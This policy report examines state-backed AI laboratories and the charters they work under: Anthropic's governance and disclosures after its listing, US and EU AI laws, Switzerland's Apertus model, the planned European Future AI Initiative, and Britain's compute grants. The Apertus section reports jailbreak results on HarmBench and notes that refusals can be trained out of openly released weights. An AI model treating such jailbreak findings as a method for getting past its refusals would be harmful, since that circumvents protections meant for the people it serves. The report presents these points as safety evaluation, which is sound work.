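# State-backed frontier AI laboratories and the charters they work under: effects on competition and oversight

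## What a sovereign charter is, and how a commercial laboratory answers for itself

Governments in Europe, Asia, the Gulf and the United States are now directly involved in building advanced artificial intelligence. Some set up laboratories, while others buy shares in existing ones, lend them processors or give them privileges that their rivals lack. This report concerns frontier laboratories, which train, or seriously try to train, AI models near the most capable in the world. OpenAI and Anthropic, the San Francisco companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, are commercial laboratories, meaning that private investors own them and no state founded them. A state-backed laboratory is one that a state founded, owns in whole or in part, or supports with material resources on stated terms.

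Under the wider policy, called sovereign AI, a government uses public resources to try to bring AI models, computers or data under its own control. Governments usually worry about dependence, because American and Chinese companies make nearly all the leading models, and a ministry or hospital that runs on a foreign system has no fallback if the supply stops. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of 185 such projects by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists further motives: keeping defence and intelligence capabilities at home, building systems that handle the national language well, and winning investment and jobs. In *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, written for the Tony Blair Institute, Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) accept that a country needs some computing capacity of its own for health care and national security, but consider full self-sufficiency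 too slow and too expensive for most. The CNAS index gives their view some support. Nvidia, an American company, supplies the processors for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects in it, so a government that builds a data centre to escape American cloud companies often still depends on American chips.

### The instruments

The phrase "sovereign AI charter" has no settled legal meaning. This report uses "sovereign charter" for any instrument by which a state founds, owns, funds or grants privileges to a laboratory and sets terms for it. In American company law, by contrast, a charter is just the document that creates a corporation. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that preceded its sale of shares to the public, gives the company's name "as specified in its charter". Delaware issued that charter but took no stake in the company and attached no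 conditions about its models.

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) draws a similar line, counting only projects that have both a documented instrument, such as a law, contract or grant agreement, and a material contribution, such as money, a state fund's investment or an allocation of processors. Press releases about "strategic partnerships" do not qualify. The minimum financial contribution is low, at $250,000 for a model project, and the index excludes the United States and China. The definition of a sovereign charter used here excludes subsidies without terms but includes American and Chinese arrangements.

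Such charters take five main forms:

- A founding statute or decree. Abu Dhabi created its Advanced Technology Research Council by law in 2020, and the council's research institute trains the Falcon models.
- Consortium statutes. Member states of the European Union can form a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal entity for shared digital projects; the Alliance for Language Technologies, dating from 2024, is one.
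- A shareholding or a special voting share. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, cites reports that India's government could take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a company that received public support. A special voting share gives its holder more say than the money invested would buy.
- A grant of money or compute with conditions. South Korea's science ministry funds a consortium under SK Telecom, in a programme for models that Korean teams build from scratch and open to commercial use.
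- Designation for privileges. In 2017 China's science ministry named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek to lead national AI platforms, each in a field of its own.

One laboratory can work under several of these at once, and the terms may be in a document that few people outside the ministry have read.

### Processors, weights and frameworks

Many charters cover compute, the processors and running time needed to train and run AI models. The unit is the GPU-hour, which is one AI processor running for one hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so a million GPU-hours would keep about 114 processors running for a year.

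According to CNAS, the main training run for SK Telecom's model, A.X K1, took about 73 days on Nvidia H200 processors, starting with 1,024 and ending with 1,536. That is between 1.8 and 2.7 million GPU-hours, or the equivalent of 205 to 307 processors running for a year. SK Telecom bought the processors itself, so the state paid for part of the project without controlling the machines.

Laws measure training differently, by the number of arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb multiplies the parameters that are active at each step by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and the result by six. A.X K1 has 33 billion active parameters and saw about 10 trillion tokens:

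6 × (33 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

This is a fiftieth of the 10²⁶ threshold at which the frontier AI laws of California and New York begin to apply, so a national flagship model can fall far below it.

SK Telecom released A.X K1 with open weights, meaning it published the numbers that make up the trained model so that anyone can download and run it. Publishing weights is a more serious decision than opening a paid service because it can't be undone. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

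### Who owns and steers a commercial laboratory

Charters differ in who owns the laboratory, who controls its compute, who can stop a release, what the laboratory must publish, and to whom it answers. The same five questions apply to a laboratory with no sovereign charter, and the answers for such a laboratory are the baseline for everything that follows.

Anthropic is the most convenient commercial case in late 2026 because it had to disclose most of the answers. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) describes this as the largest offering on record, ahead of the $75 billion raised in June by SpaceX, whose AI arm makes the Grok models. Anthropic's accounts are those of a laboratory, while Google and Meta, which have traded publicly for years, report on much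 larger businesses that include their laboratories.

Anthropic separates ownership from control. Ordinary Class A shares carry one vote each. The seven co-founders hold, through their own company, a single Class F share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters and no claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, holds a single Class T share that lets it elect a majority of the board. Public shareholders therefore have votes, though never enough to defeat the founders. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) goes slightly too far in concluding that they will have no voice at all.

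It is harder to settle how far the trust could overrule the founders. The Tech Portal counts four of the seven directors as the trust's. *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a copy of a news story on the aggregator HeadTopics, reports that the trust chooses three directors outright and nominates a seventh, whose vote could be decisive. A committee that the founders probably control must accept that nominee. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Before the listing, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, had found no override in the certificate of incorporation and supposed that any must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. If the later readings are right, the trust constrains outside investors more than it constrains the founders.

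The company is also a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a stated purpose, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, which excludes affected people who hold no shares. The plaintiffs in an unlisted company need 2 per cent of the shares between them, while in a listed company shares worth $2 million are enough. At Anthropic's offer price, 2 per cent would have cost about $22 billion, so the listing made many more investors eligible to sue.

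Anthropic gets most of its compute through contracts. It decides what to run, but other companies own much of the infrastructure. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic with computing, and each holds a stake in it worth more than $100 billion.

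Management and the board normally decide whether to hold back a model. The trust has no direct say. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust acts through the directors it elects and removes, and cannot dismiss the chief executive. Neither California nor New York requires official approval before a release, but the federal government has intervened. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that in June 2026 federal officials in effect limited how Anthropic could deploy its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time.

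### Investors and customers

Securities law requires a laboratory to publish a great deal of information for potential investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, checks whether the disclosure is complete and honest. It does not judge whether the business is a good idea, and the cover of Anthropic's filing carries the standard notice that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved the shares. Once its shares are listed, a laboratory must file quarterly and annual reports and promptly disclose material events. The SEC can sue a company over misleading statements, and so can shareholders who lost money because of them.

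The resulting disclosure serves investors more than the public. The Los Angeles Times columnist found nearly 100 pages of risk factors in the 318-page filing, including a warning that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing says little about the risks to everybody else. That is roughly what to expect of a prospectus. An investor can learn from it what the processors will cost, including the amount due next year, but has no comparable right to the results of a test for dangerous capabilities unless they bear on the value of the shares.

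Customers can enforce their contracts in court, and they can leave. Kalash points to a further protection in Europe, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product and makes its maker liable for defects without proof of fault. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and individuals who suffer harm can bring claims themselves.

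### The AI laws

The European Union's AI Act reaches furthest. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, with a grace period until August 2027 for models already on the market. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. A provider must publish a summary of the content used to train the model and keep technical documentation ready for the authorities. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the provider must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Most of this material goes only to the regulator. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a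 model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Developers must also protect whistleblowers and report within 15 days any critical safety incident, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. The state's attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, so in December 2026 developers are preparing for them but are not yet bound by them. New York copied California's thresholds, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large frontier developer has annual revenue above $500 million. The count of operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement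 learning, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, and the revenue includes that of affiliates. A laboratory that relied on grants could therefore pass the computing threshold without ever qualifying as a large frontier developer.

Every frontier developer subject to New York's rules will have to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, and report any critical safety incident within 72 hours. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must also alert the police or another public-safety authority within 24 hours, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Large developers must also publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. The framework must cover how they assess catastrophic risks, protect the weights of unreleased models and govern themselves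 internally.

Some of the most useful information will not be public. Every three months, a large developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, and the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the state must provide a confidential channel for it. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, large developers must also share the regulator's costs and file a disclosure statement, which names the owners if the company is privately or closely held.

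The regulator is a new office, DIGIT, inside New York's Department of Financial Services. It shares enforcement with the state's attorney general, who announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November. Members of the public can report an incident to DIGIT, but IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* states that they cannot sue under the Act. Illinois has similar requirements, but according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, developers there will also have to undergo independent audits of their compliance, which California and New York do not require.

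New York caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $3 million in less than half an hour. The EU can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its annual turnover. For Anthropic, 3 per cent of revenue for just the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion.

ARI's more fundamental complaint, beyond the size of the fines, is that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. It also says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. The claim about the law seems largely right for the American states, where a developer writes its own safety framework and is then legally bound to follow it. The law firm Davis Polk summarises the central duty in New York as being to implement,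 publish and adhere to such a framework. A company that promises little therefore has few commitments it could breach. ARI's claim fits the EU less well, because the AI Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks and the Commission can pull a model from the market, although the provider still makes the first assessment of what those risks are.

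## Public non-profit laboratories: Switzerland's Apertus and the European Future AI Initiative

A commercial laboratory has to satisfy its investors, its customers and a few new AI laws. A public laboratory has no investors and may have no paying customers, so most of its obligations to the public must come from the terms on which it gets money and machines, or from the way its researchers like to work. Europe's one finished example is Apertus, a public model that Switzerland released in September 2025. On 2 December 2026 seven EU governments launched a much larger non-profit laboratory in Paris, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), but it is still a plan, with no director, registered company or reserved processors.

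### Who built Apertus, and with what

Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025), the technical report on the first version, lists about a hundred contributors, including two advisers from the law firm Vischer. The work was part of a wider research programme, the Swiss AI Initiative. Its stated aims did not include matching OpenAI; they were to train a model only on data that its makers could defend using, and to serve languages that other models neglect. The nearest thing to a sovereign charter here is a grant of computing time, although largely the same institutions gave it and used it.

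CSCS ran the training on Alps, a supercomputer with 10,752 Nvidia Grace Hopper processors. Training the larger of the two Apertus models took between 2,048 and 4,096 of them for several months. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that the main run used about 6 million GPU-hours, excluding failures and downtime. They think the run could realistically be done in 90 days on 4,096 processors if everything were in working order, which comes to about 8.8 million GPU-hours.

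Having the computing centre inside the project helped. The engineers traced crashes to a fault in the Linux kernel, and erratic speeds to a bug in the processor driver and mismatched versions of the network software. They could also postpone updates on the machines training Apertus while other users of Alps received theirs. A laboratory that rents its processors would have to ask its provider to do all of this.

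The team estimates the training compute at 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations. The rule of thumb from the previous section gives nearly the same figure for a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Apertus was trained with about three times the compute used for SK Telecom's A.X K1. This is two thirds of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk and one fifteenth of the threshold used in California and New York.

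### Open from the data upwards

Most "open" models are open only in their weights, and their makers reveal little about the training data beyond its size. The Apertus team published much more: the finished 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, intermediate versions saved during training, the training code, the evaluation tools, the logs of the main runs, and the scripts that rebuild the training data from public sources. An outsider can in principle check each step, or repeat it given enough processors. For training content, the AI Act requires only a public summary.

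The data rules were also strict. A website can use a small file, robots.txt, to tell automated crawlers which pages they may collect. Developers who respect the file usually follow the version in place on the day of the crawl. The Apertus team also applied the refusals in force in January 2025 to older crawls, so if a newspaper had recently blocked AI crawlers, its pages were removed even from data collected years earlier. The team removed personal data and toxic text, and used only permissively licensed code. It said it aimed to comply with the data provisions of the AI Act and similar laws. The remaining data contained 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40 per cent of the tokens not in English.

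Language models sometimes recite their training data word for word, which is a problem for copyright and for privacy. The Apertus team's remedy was the "goldfish loss". In ordinary training, a model predicts each token from the tokens before it, and the procedure corrects the model for every error. The goldfish version skips some tokens when it computes the error:

L(θ) = −(1/|G|) Σᵢ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

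Here P is the probability that the model, with weights θ, gives to the correct token xᵢ. Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens that aren't skipped. The team skipped about one token in fifty, using a calculation on the preceding 50 tokens to choose which. The same tokens are therefore skipped every time a passage appears, so the model never learns to predict them there. A passage of 500 tokens has about ten skipped tokens, and the model is likely to make a mistake at one of them when reciting the passage.

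To test this, the team planted excerpts from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, in the training data up to 128 times each. It then gave the model the start of an excerpt and compared the continuation with the original. On a scale where 1 means identical, the overlap stayed around 0.18, about the same as for unplanted texts. The overlap reached 0.7 or more in 22 of 10,672 probes, all from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. Copies of these circulate on the web with different line breaks, which moves the gaps, so one copy supplies the words that another leaves out. Those works are free to copy, but a copyrighted news story syndicated to fifty sites in slightly different layouts could be reproduced in the same way.

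### What the scores showed in 2025

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared Apertus with about twenty other models. The table gives some of their results for the larger Apertus model after its final training as a chatbot. OLMo 2 comes from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, and is as open as Apertus. Only the weights of Llama 3.3 (Meta) and Qwen2.5 (Alibaba) are open.

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
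|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, English (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| General knowledge, 15 languages (Global-MMLU) | 62.7 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| Regional knowledge, 44 languages (INCLUDE) | 58.2 | 52.9 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| Competition mathematics (Hendrycks Math) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 30.6 | 35.0 | 59.6 | 46.9 |

The team's claim that Apertus is the leading fully open language model is fair for multilingual work but doubtful otherwise, since OLMo 2 did better on English knowledge, mathematics and science with less than half the parameters. Apertus was strongest in the multilingual work its mandate emphasized. It translated better than Llama 3.3 between German and all six written varieties of Romansh, Switzerland's fourth official language. Before its chatbot training, it also scored highest of the models compared on XCOPA, a multilingual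 test of common-sense reasoning.

The gap to Llama and Qwen has several likely causes. Most of the competing models had an extra stage of reinforcement learning that improves mathematics and coding, and Apertus did not. The team also suspects that it set the learning rate, the size of each correction during training, too low for the larger model. That would fit the unusually small difference between the 70-billion and 8-billion versions. The team did not have time to try other values at full size. It also tried less precise arithmetic, which made training about 26 per cent faster, but the error then rose sharply and the team went back to the old method.

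The project added to research in ways the table does not capture. In a small-scale trial, a model with the team's changes to the architecture and training method needed 30 to 40 per cent fewer tokens than a standard design to reach the same error. Because the code is public, any laboratory can adopt these changes.

As of December 2026, these scores are out of date. Apertus already trailed open-weight models from 2024 when it was released, so it was never near the frontier, and its training compute was also too small to put it there. The team hopes to use other designs in later versions, such as a mixture of experts, in which only part of the model processes each token. Apertus is much stronger evidence about how a public laboratory can run and what it can publish than about whether such a laboratory can compete.

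### Whose values, and who decided on the release

The Swiss AI Charter lists eleven principles for how the Apertus chatbot should behave, including preventing harm, human agency and respectful communication. It is not an agreement between a state and a laboratory. The team used the charter to train the model's answers on controversial topics. Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, scored candidate answers from 1 to 9 for how well they followed it. Qwen3-32B then compared the five best answers in pairs, and the team trained Apertus to favour the higher-ranked ones.

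The team also surveyed people about the principles. Among those who took a side, an average of 97.3 per cent agreed that chatbots should follow them. The least popular principle, on respecting the limits of professional competence, got 92.6 per cent. Hernández-Cano and colleagues conclude that the charter captures shared Swiss values. The percentages support this less than they seem to, because few people in any country will object to preventing harm or to respectful communication. A second task, in which people ranked the principles by importance, is more informative. Standards of knowledge and reasoning ranked far ahead of the rest, while collective decision-making and long-term sustainability ranked low. Still, the team did consult the public, which none of the AI laws described in the previous section requires a laboratory to do.

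The project was only partly self-sufficient. The Swiss institutions controlled the machine, the data pipeline and the decision to publish. However, a Chinese model rated the Swissness of the answers, an American company made the processors, and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, was a slightly modified version of one from the French company Mistral.

Publishing weights limits what safety training can achieve, since anyone who downloads a model can train its refusals away. Hernández-Cano and colleagues accept this and put their effort into filtering the data before training. They chose not to pursue resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Whoever runs Apertus as a service is supposed to add that protection. The filters they describe remove opted-out pages, personal data and toxic language, but would not catch a description of a dangerous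 chemical process written in inoffensive language.

The Apertus models' results on HarmBench, which measures how often models can be prompted into giving harmful answers, fit this approach. Lower scores are better, and the larger model scored 10.3 on plain requests but 36.2 with human-written jailbreaks. Its overall score of 31.9 was worse than that of most fully open models but better than Llama 3.3's 38.8. A multilingual safety test produced similar results across 12 languages but did not cover the other 1,800 or so in the training data.

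Before the release, the team tested by hand whether the model would help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, medical disinformation, false claims about private individuals, and propaganda in small languages. It saw room for improvement but nothing it thought justified a delay. The people who built the model also judged whether it was fit to publish, much as managers do at a commercial laboratory. This probably did little harm with Apertus, because stronger models were already free to download. A public laboratory with far more compute could not assume the same.

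### The European Future AI Initiative

EFAI is meant to have far more compute. Its founding states are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, and the European Commission supports it. The French presidency's launch text, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes an open, non-profit research laboratory for projects that are too long-term for venture capital and too demanding in computing and engineering for universities. The laboratory is also supposed to keep researchers in Europe and produce start-ups.

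According to Libnanews, a Lebanese news site, the laboratory will work on models of the physical world, new learning methods, simulation, and tools that speed up scientific research. A model of the physical world predicts, for example, how a scene will change after an action. The laboratory is not supposed to build another chatbot. These are only general directions, and the laboratory's management will choose the first projects. EFAI is therefore a bet that the next important advance will come from something other than larger language models. If the bet is wrong, Europe may have a good research institute and still depend on foreign models.

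The participating states are preparing a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), the EU's legal form for shared digital projects, to pool their public computing capacity with capacity available at European level. The laboratory will be a separate non-profit European company with the consortium as its shareholder. It will hire the researchers, pick the projects and divide the compute among them. Governments would thus own the laboratory through the consortium and supply its computers, but its managers would make the daily scientific decisions.

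An advisory committee already in place will help choose the management, the first scientific priorities and the rules for allocating public resources. Its members include Menna El-Assady of ETH Zurich, Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck network in Germany and the physicist Marylou Gabrié of the École normale supérieure in Paris. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, a Polish newspaper report, also lists Piotr Sankowski, director of the IDEAS research institute in Poland. The researchers and entrepreneurs on the committee serve in a personal capacity, so they cannot commit their institutions to anything.

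### The law behind the consortium

The EU created the EDIC in December 2022, in the decision that set up its Digital Decade Policy Programme. With an EDIC, member states do not have to negotiate a treaty or borrow one country's form of association. Under the text as adopted in 2022, at least three member states apply to the European Commission and submit draft statutes and a technical description of the project. The Commission assesses the application, consults a committee of member-state representatives, and either sets up the consortium or rejects the application. The consortium becomes a legal person when the Commission's decision enters into force.

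Member states that contribute can become voting members. The contribution need not be money, so in EFAI's case a government could presumably qualify by providing processor hours. Governments that contribute nothing may attend as observers. The members meet in an assembly, which adopts the budget and appoints a director. The statutes set the voting rights, including any weighting. Companies and countries outside the EU may join if the statutes allow it, but the member states together must keep a majority of the votes, however much the others contribute. The Commission takes part in the assembly without a vote, but it can veto decisions on activities that receive money from EU programmes it manages centrally.

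The consortium must publish an annual report on its activities and finances and send it to the Commission. If the consortium seriously breaks the rules, the Commission can, as a last resort, revoke the decision that created it. The European Court of Auditors may examine any money that comes from the EU budget. Other audits depend on the consortium's statutes and on the law of the country where it has its seat.

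EFAI has a gap in oversight because the duty to publish an annual report binds only the consortium, while the company below it will employ the researchers and hold the results. The consortium has a shareholder's ordinary powers over the company. What the company must tell the public will depend on company law, its articles of association and, once it puts a general-purpose model on the market, the AI Act. The founders could write stronger duties into the articles, such as publishing safety test results or letting an outside body delay a release.

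EFAI has none of these arrangements yet. Each state must complete a national procedure to join, and the Commission has promised to speed up its part of the approval.

### Promised money and planned hours

The launch figures mix money, services and intentions.

| Resource | Who provides it | Form | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than €1 billion for the first phase | All contributors | Partly in kind | Headline total |
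| €800 million over five years | Founding private partners, including AMD and Schwarz Digits | Money, computing time and engineering support | Announced as a commitment; shares of each partner not public |
| 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years | The seven states | Time on public computers | Planned, not reserved |

Only the second row is a commitment, and nobody outside the project knows how much of it is cash. Libnanews notes that the founders have disclosed neither each company's share nor the sum the laboratory will actually receive. A processor maker that values its own equipment at list price can report a contribution much larger than what it costs the company.

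The commitment in the third row is even less firm. The Élysée writes that the countries are "planning" to provide the GPU-hours, whereas Super Express reports that they are analysing whether they can, with 100 million a year as the upper figure. The hours probably account for little of the headline total. The €800 million leaves about €200 million of the first billion, so 500 million GPU-hours over five years would have to be valued at about 40 cents each, which looks cheap for recent processors.

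If the states deliver everything, the laboratory will have a useful but modest machine at its disposal:

100,000,000 GPU-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 11,400 processors running all year

This is slightly more than the whole of Alps. It would cover 11 to 16 training runs a year like that of the larger Apertus model, depending on whether downtime is counted. A single run using the full year's allowance, on similar processors at similar efficiency, would perform roughly 0.8 to 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, around the point where the Californian and New York laws start to apply. That would leave nothing for the experiments a research laboratory needs. The laboratory would reach the EU's much lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations with 9 to 13 million GPU-hours, so the Act's duties for models with systemic risk could apply to quite an ordinary project there, provided that the result counts as a general-purpose model.

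Europe is planning larger infrastructure elsewhere. Forsal.pl's *Polska stawia na AI. Rząd otwiera drogę do udziału w europejskiej Gigafabryce* describes Poland's bid for one of the EU's medium-sized AI gigafactories, which would start with the equivalent of at least 25,000 Nvidia H100 processors and grow to at least 75,000. EFAI's hours amount to less than half of that first stage. EFAI is even further behind the leading American laboratories. Its entire billion is about 2 per cent of the $69.8 billion in commitments that Anthropic has to meet within twelve months.

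A yearly total also does not show how the processors are distributed. Training one large model requires thousands of processors on the same fast network, as the 4,096 for Apertus were, so hours scattered over seven countries cannot just be added together. An equal share from each state would be about 14 million hours, or 1,600 processors running all year. Taken in one block, the same share would provide 4,096 processors for 145 days, enough to train another Apertus. Large experiments will therefore be easier if computing centres clear their machines for months at a time than if they offer only the hours other users leave over. The founders have not yet said which sites will provide the hours or how the states will divide them.

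### What the founders have left open

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that advocates a very similar body called the "Frontier AI Initiative", argues that a public-private non-profit can take on risky research that commercial laboratories have less reason to attempt. It also expects such a body to avoid the pressure to "release or perish" that competition between companies, and between the United States and China, puts on leading laboratories. Private capital would later take over the successful projects.

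The first half of the argument is persuasive, since a laboratory without investors can spend three years on an idea that fails. The second half depends on the governments behind it, which sound impatient. According to Kronen Zeitung's *Europas Tech-Avantgarde plant große KI-Aufholjagd*, President Macron spoke in Paris on the day of the launch of a race with the United States and China that Europe wanted to win, while the Commission was working on an equity fund for European technology. A ministry that has given up millions of processor hours will want results, so EFAI may still face pressure to make announcements even without shareholders who want profits.

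Licences are the most obvious omission. Libnanews reports that the founders have not set any for the results, the models or the weights. The launch text promises both open science and start-ups. These goals are compatible if the laboratory publishes everything and start-ups compete on what they build with it, but they conflict if a start-up's value depends on exclusive rights to a model. The Apertus team chose permissive licences for its results, models and weights at the start, but it had no corporate partners to consult.

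Libnanews and Super Express do not report any safety policy either. A laboratory that works on simulation and physical models may produce systems whose risks differ from a chatbot's, and existing tests such as HarmBench would measure little of those risks. Openness makes the omission more serious, because the laboratory cannot recall published weights. The natural time to decide who tests a model and who can withhold it is while the states are drafting the statutes and articles, before researchers have a finished model and a conference deadline.

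The private partners' influence is also undefined. AMD, an American company, competes with Nvidia, whose processors trained Apertus. If AMD provides its own hardware, the laboratory's researchers will write and publish software for it, which would help AMD win other customers. This may suit Europe because it would reduce dependence on Nvidia, but the laboratory would still depend on American suppliers.

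Schwarz Digits, the IT arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl and Kaufland, is also competing to build an AI gigafactory, according to WNOZ's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories*. In the gigafactory programme, private consortia build and run the data centres, and governments promise to buy some of the services. If Schwarz Digits wins, it could sell computing time to the governments that supply EFAI while helping to fund the laboratory that uses it.

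Such interests are a reason to publish the partnership agreements and to keep the companies out of decisions on how the laboratory allots compute, but not to refuse the partners' help. The law on EDICs protects the states' majority in the consortium, and the founders have announced no private shareholder in the company. Yet the companies' €800 million is the only firm commitment so far, and a partner can have influence without a vote if it can reduce its contribution. The organisers plan to begin operations in the second quarter of 2027 and to announce further contributors then. Before that they have to appoint the management, set up both entities and secure the processor hours.

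## Public computing time for chosen companies: the United Kingdom, India and South Korea

The United Kingdom, India and South Korea support private companies, which keep their owners and sell what they build, whereas EFAI's founders plan to give public processors to a laboratory they own. Supporting existing companies is quicker than founding a laboratory, because they already have engineers and often a product. But the government has to decide which companies deserve help, and the companies owe it only what the award specifies. The United Kingdom chooses much as a venture capital firm would, India took applications month by month, and South Korea runs a contest that eliminates teams.

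### What Britain offers

In April 2026, the British government announced the first awards from its £500 million Sovereign AI fund. The fund buys shares in young companies on the same terms as private investors, and also offers things those investors can't supply. The table combines the terms in the fund's *Backing British AI Startups* and *Offer Beyond Investment* with those in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*.

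| Support | Size | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Usually £1 million to £10 million per company | Shares at market terms |
| Computing time | Up to 1 million GPU-hours per company | Free; for some recipients, the fund gets first refusal on future investments |
| Research contracts | Up to £100 million in total | The company keeps its intellectual property |
| Visas | Decisions within one working day, with ten free visas at first | For companies in which the fund invests |

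The upper limit on the fund's investments is uncertain. Its home page gives £10 million in the text but £20 million in the search-engine description, and the business network Boardwave also gives the higher figure. Boardwave adds that companies with research contracts keep ownership of the results but must let the government use them. The contracts give start-ups an early public-sector customer. The first projects are in the health service, defence, efficient computing and the safe use of AI agents.

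A million GPU-hours, or about 114 processors running all year, is generous for a start-up but only a sixth of what the main training run for the larger Apertus model used. At the Swiss team's efficiency, it would provide about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, a ninth of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk and about a ninetieth of the threshold in California and New York. A British company therefore can't train a frontier model from scratch on its public allocation alone. It needs to use private money for the rest or start from an existing model.

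### How the fund chooses

The computing time comes from the AI Research Resource, a network of public supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Applicants must do substantial AI research in Britain. The fund then judges their strategic relevance to the country, their growth prospects, the technical quality of the proposal and whether they need as much computing as they request. Strategic relevance is the criterion most open to interpretation. A drug company and a maker of defence software can both claim it, and an official has to decide which claim is stronger.

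Demand soon exceeded what the machines could supply. By June the fund had received more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU-hours, as it reported in the UK Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). According to the government notice *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), Isambard-AI has 5,444 processors, which gives

5,444 processors × 8,760 hours ≈ 47.7 million GPU-hours a year

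The applicants had thus asked for about 17 months of time on the whole machine, which researchers also use. The fund responded by doubling the computing time available to start-ups and has since closed the application round.

Companies and researchers outside the fund's programme can apply to a separate call, the *AI open access call*, which offers up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, with 50,000 to 1.4 million for each project. Its largest award is bigger than the fund's maximum, so "sovereign" companies benefit more from the combination of computing, money, visas and government contacts than from the hours themselves. Awards by either route must comply with the Subsidy Control Act 2022, the law on when public bodies may favour particular businesses.

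The published offer does not require recipients to release weights, data or code, so a rival can apply for computing hours of its own but has no claim on what a recipient builds. This is normal for an investor, who wants the company to have something valuable to sell, but it makes the British programme much less open than Apertus, which released all three to the public.

### Mostly chips, medicine and defence

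Few of the fund's companies are trying to build a general-purpose model. The fund first bought shares in Callosum, which makes software that lets different models and chips work together. Six other companies got computing time: Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey. By August the fund had backed 11 companies and invested in five of them, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026). The fifth investment was in the chip designer Olix.

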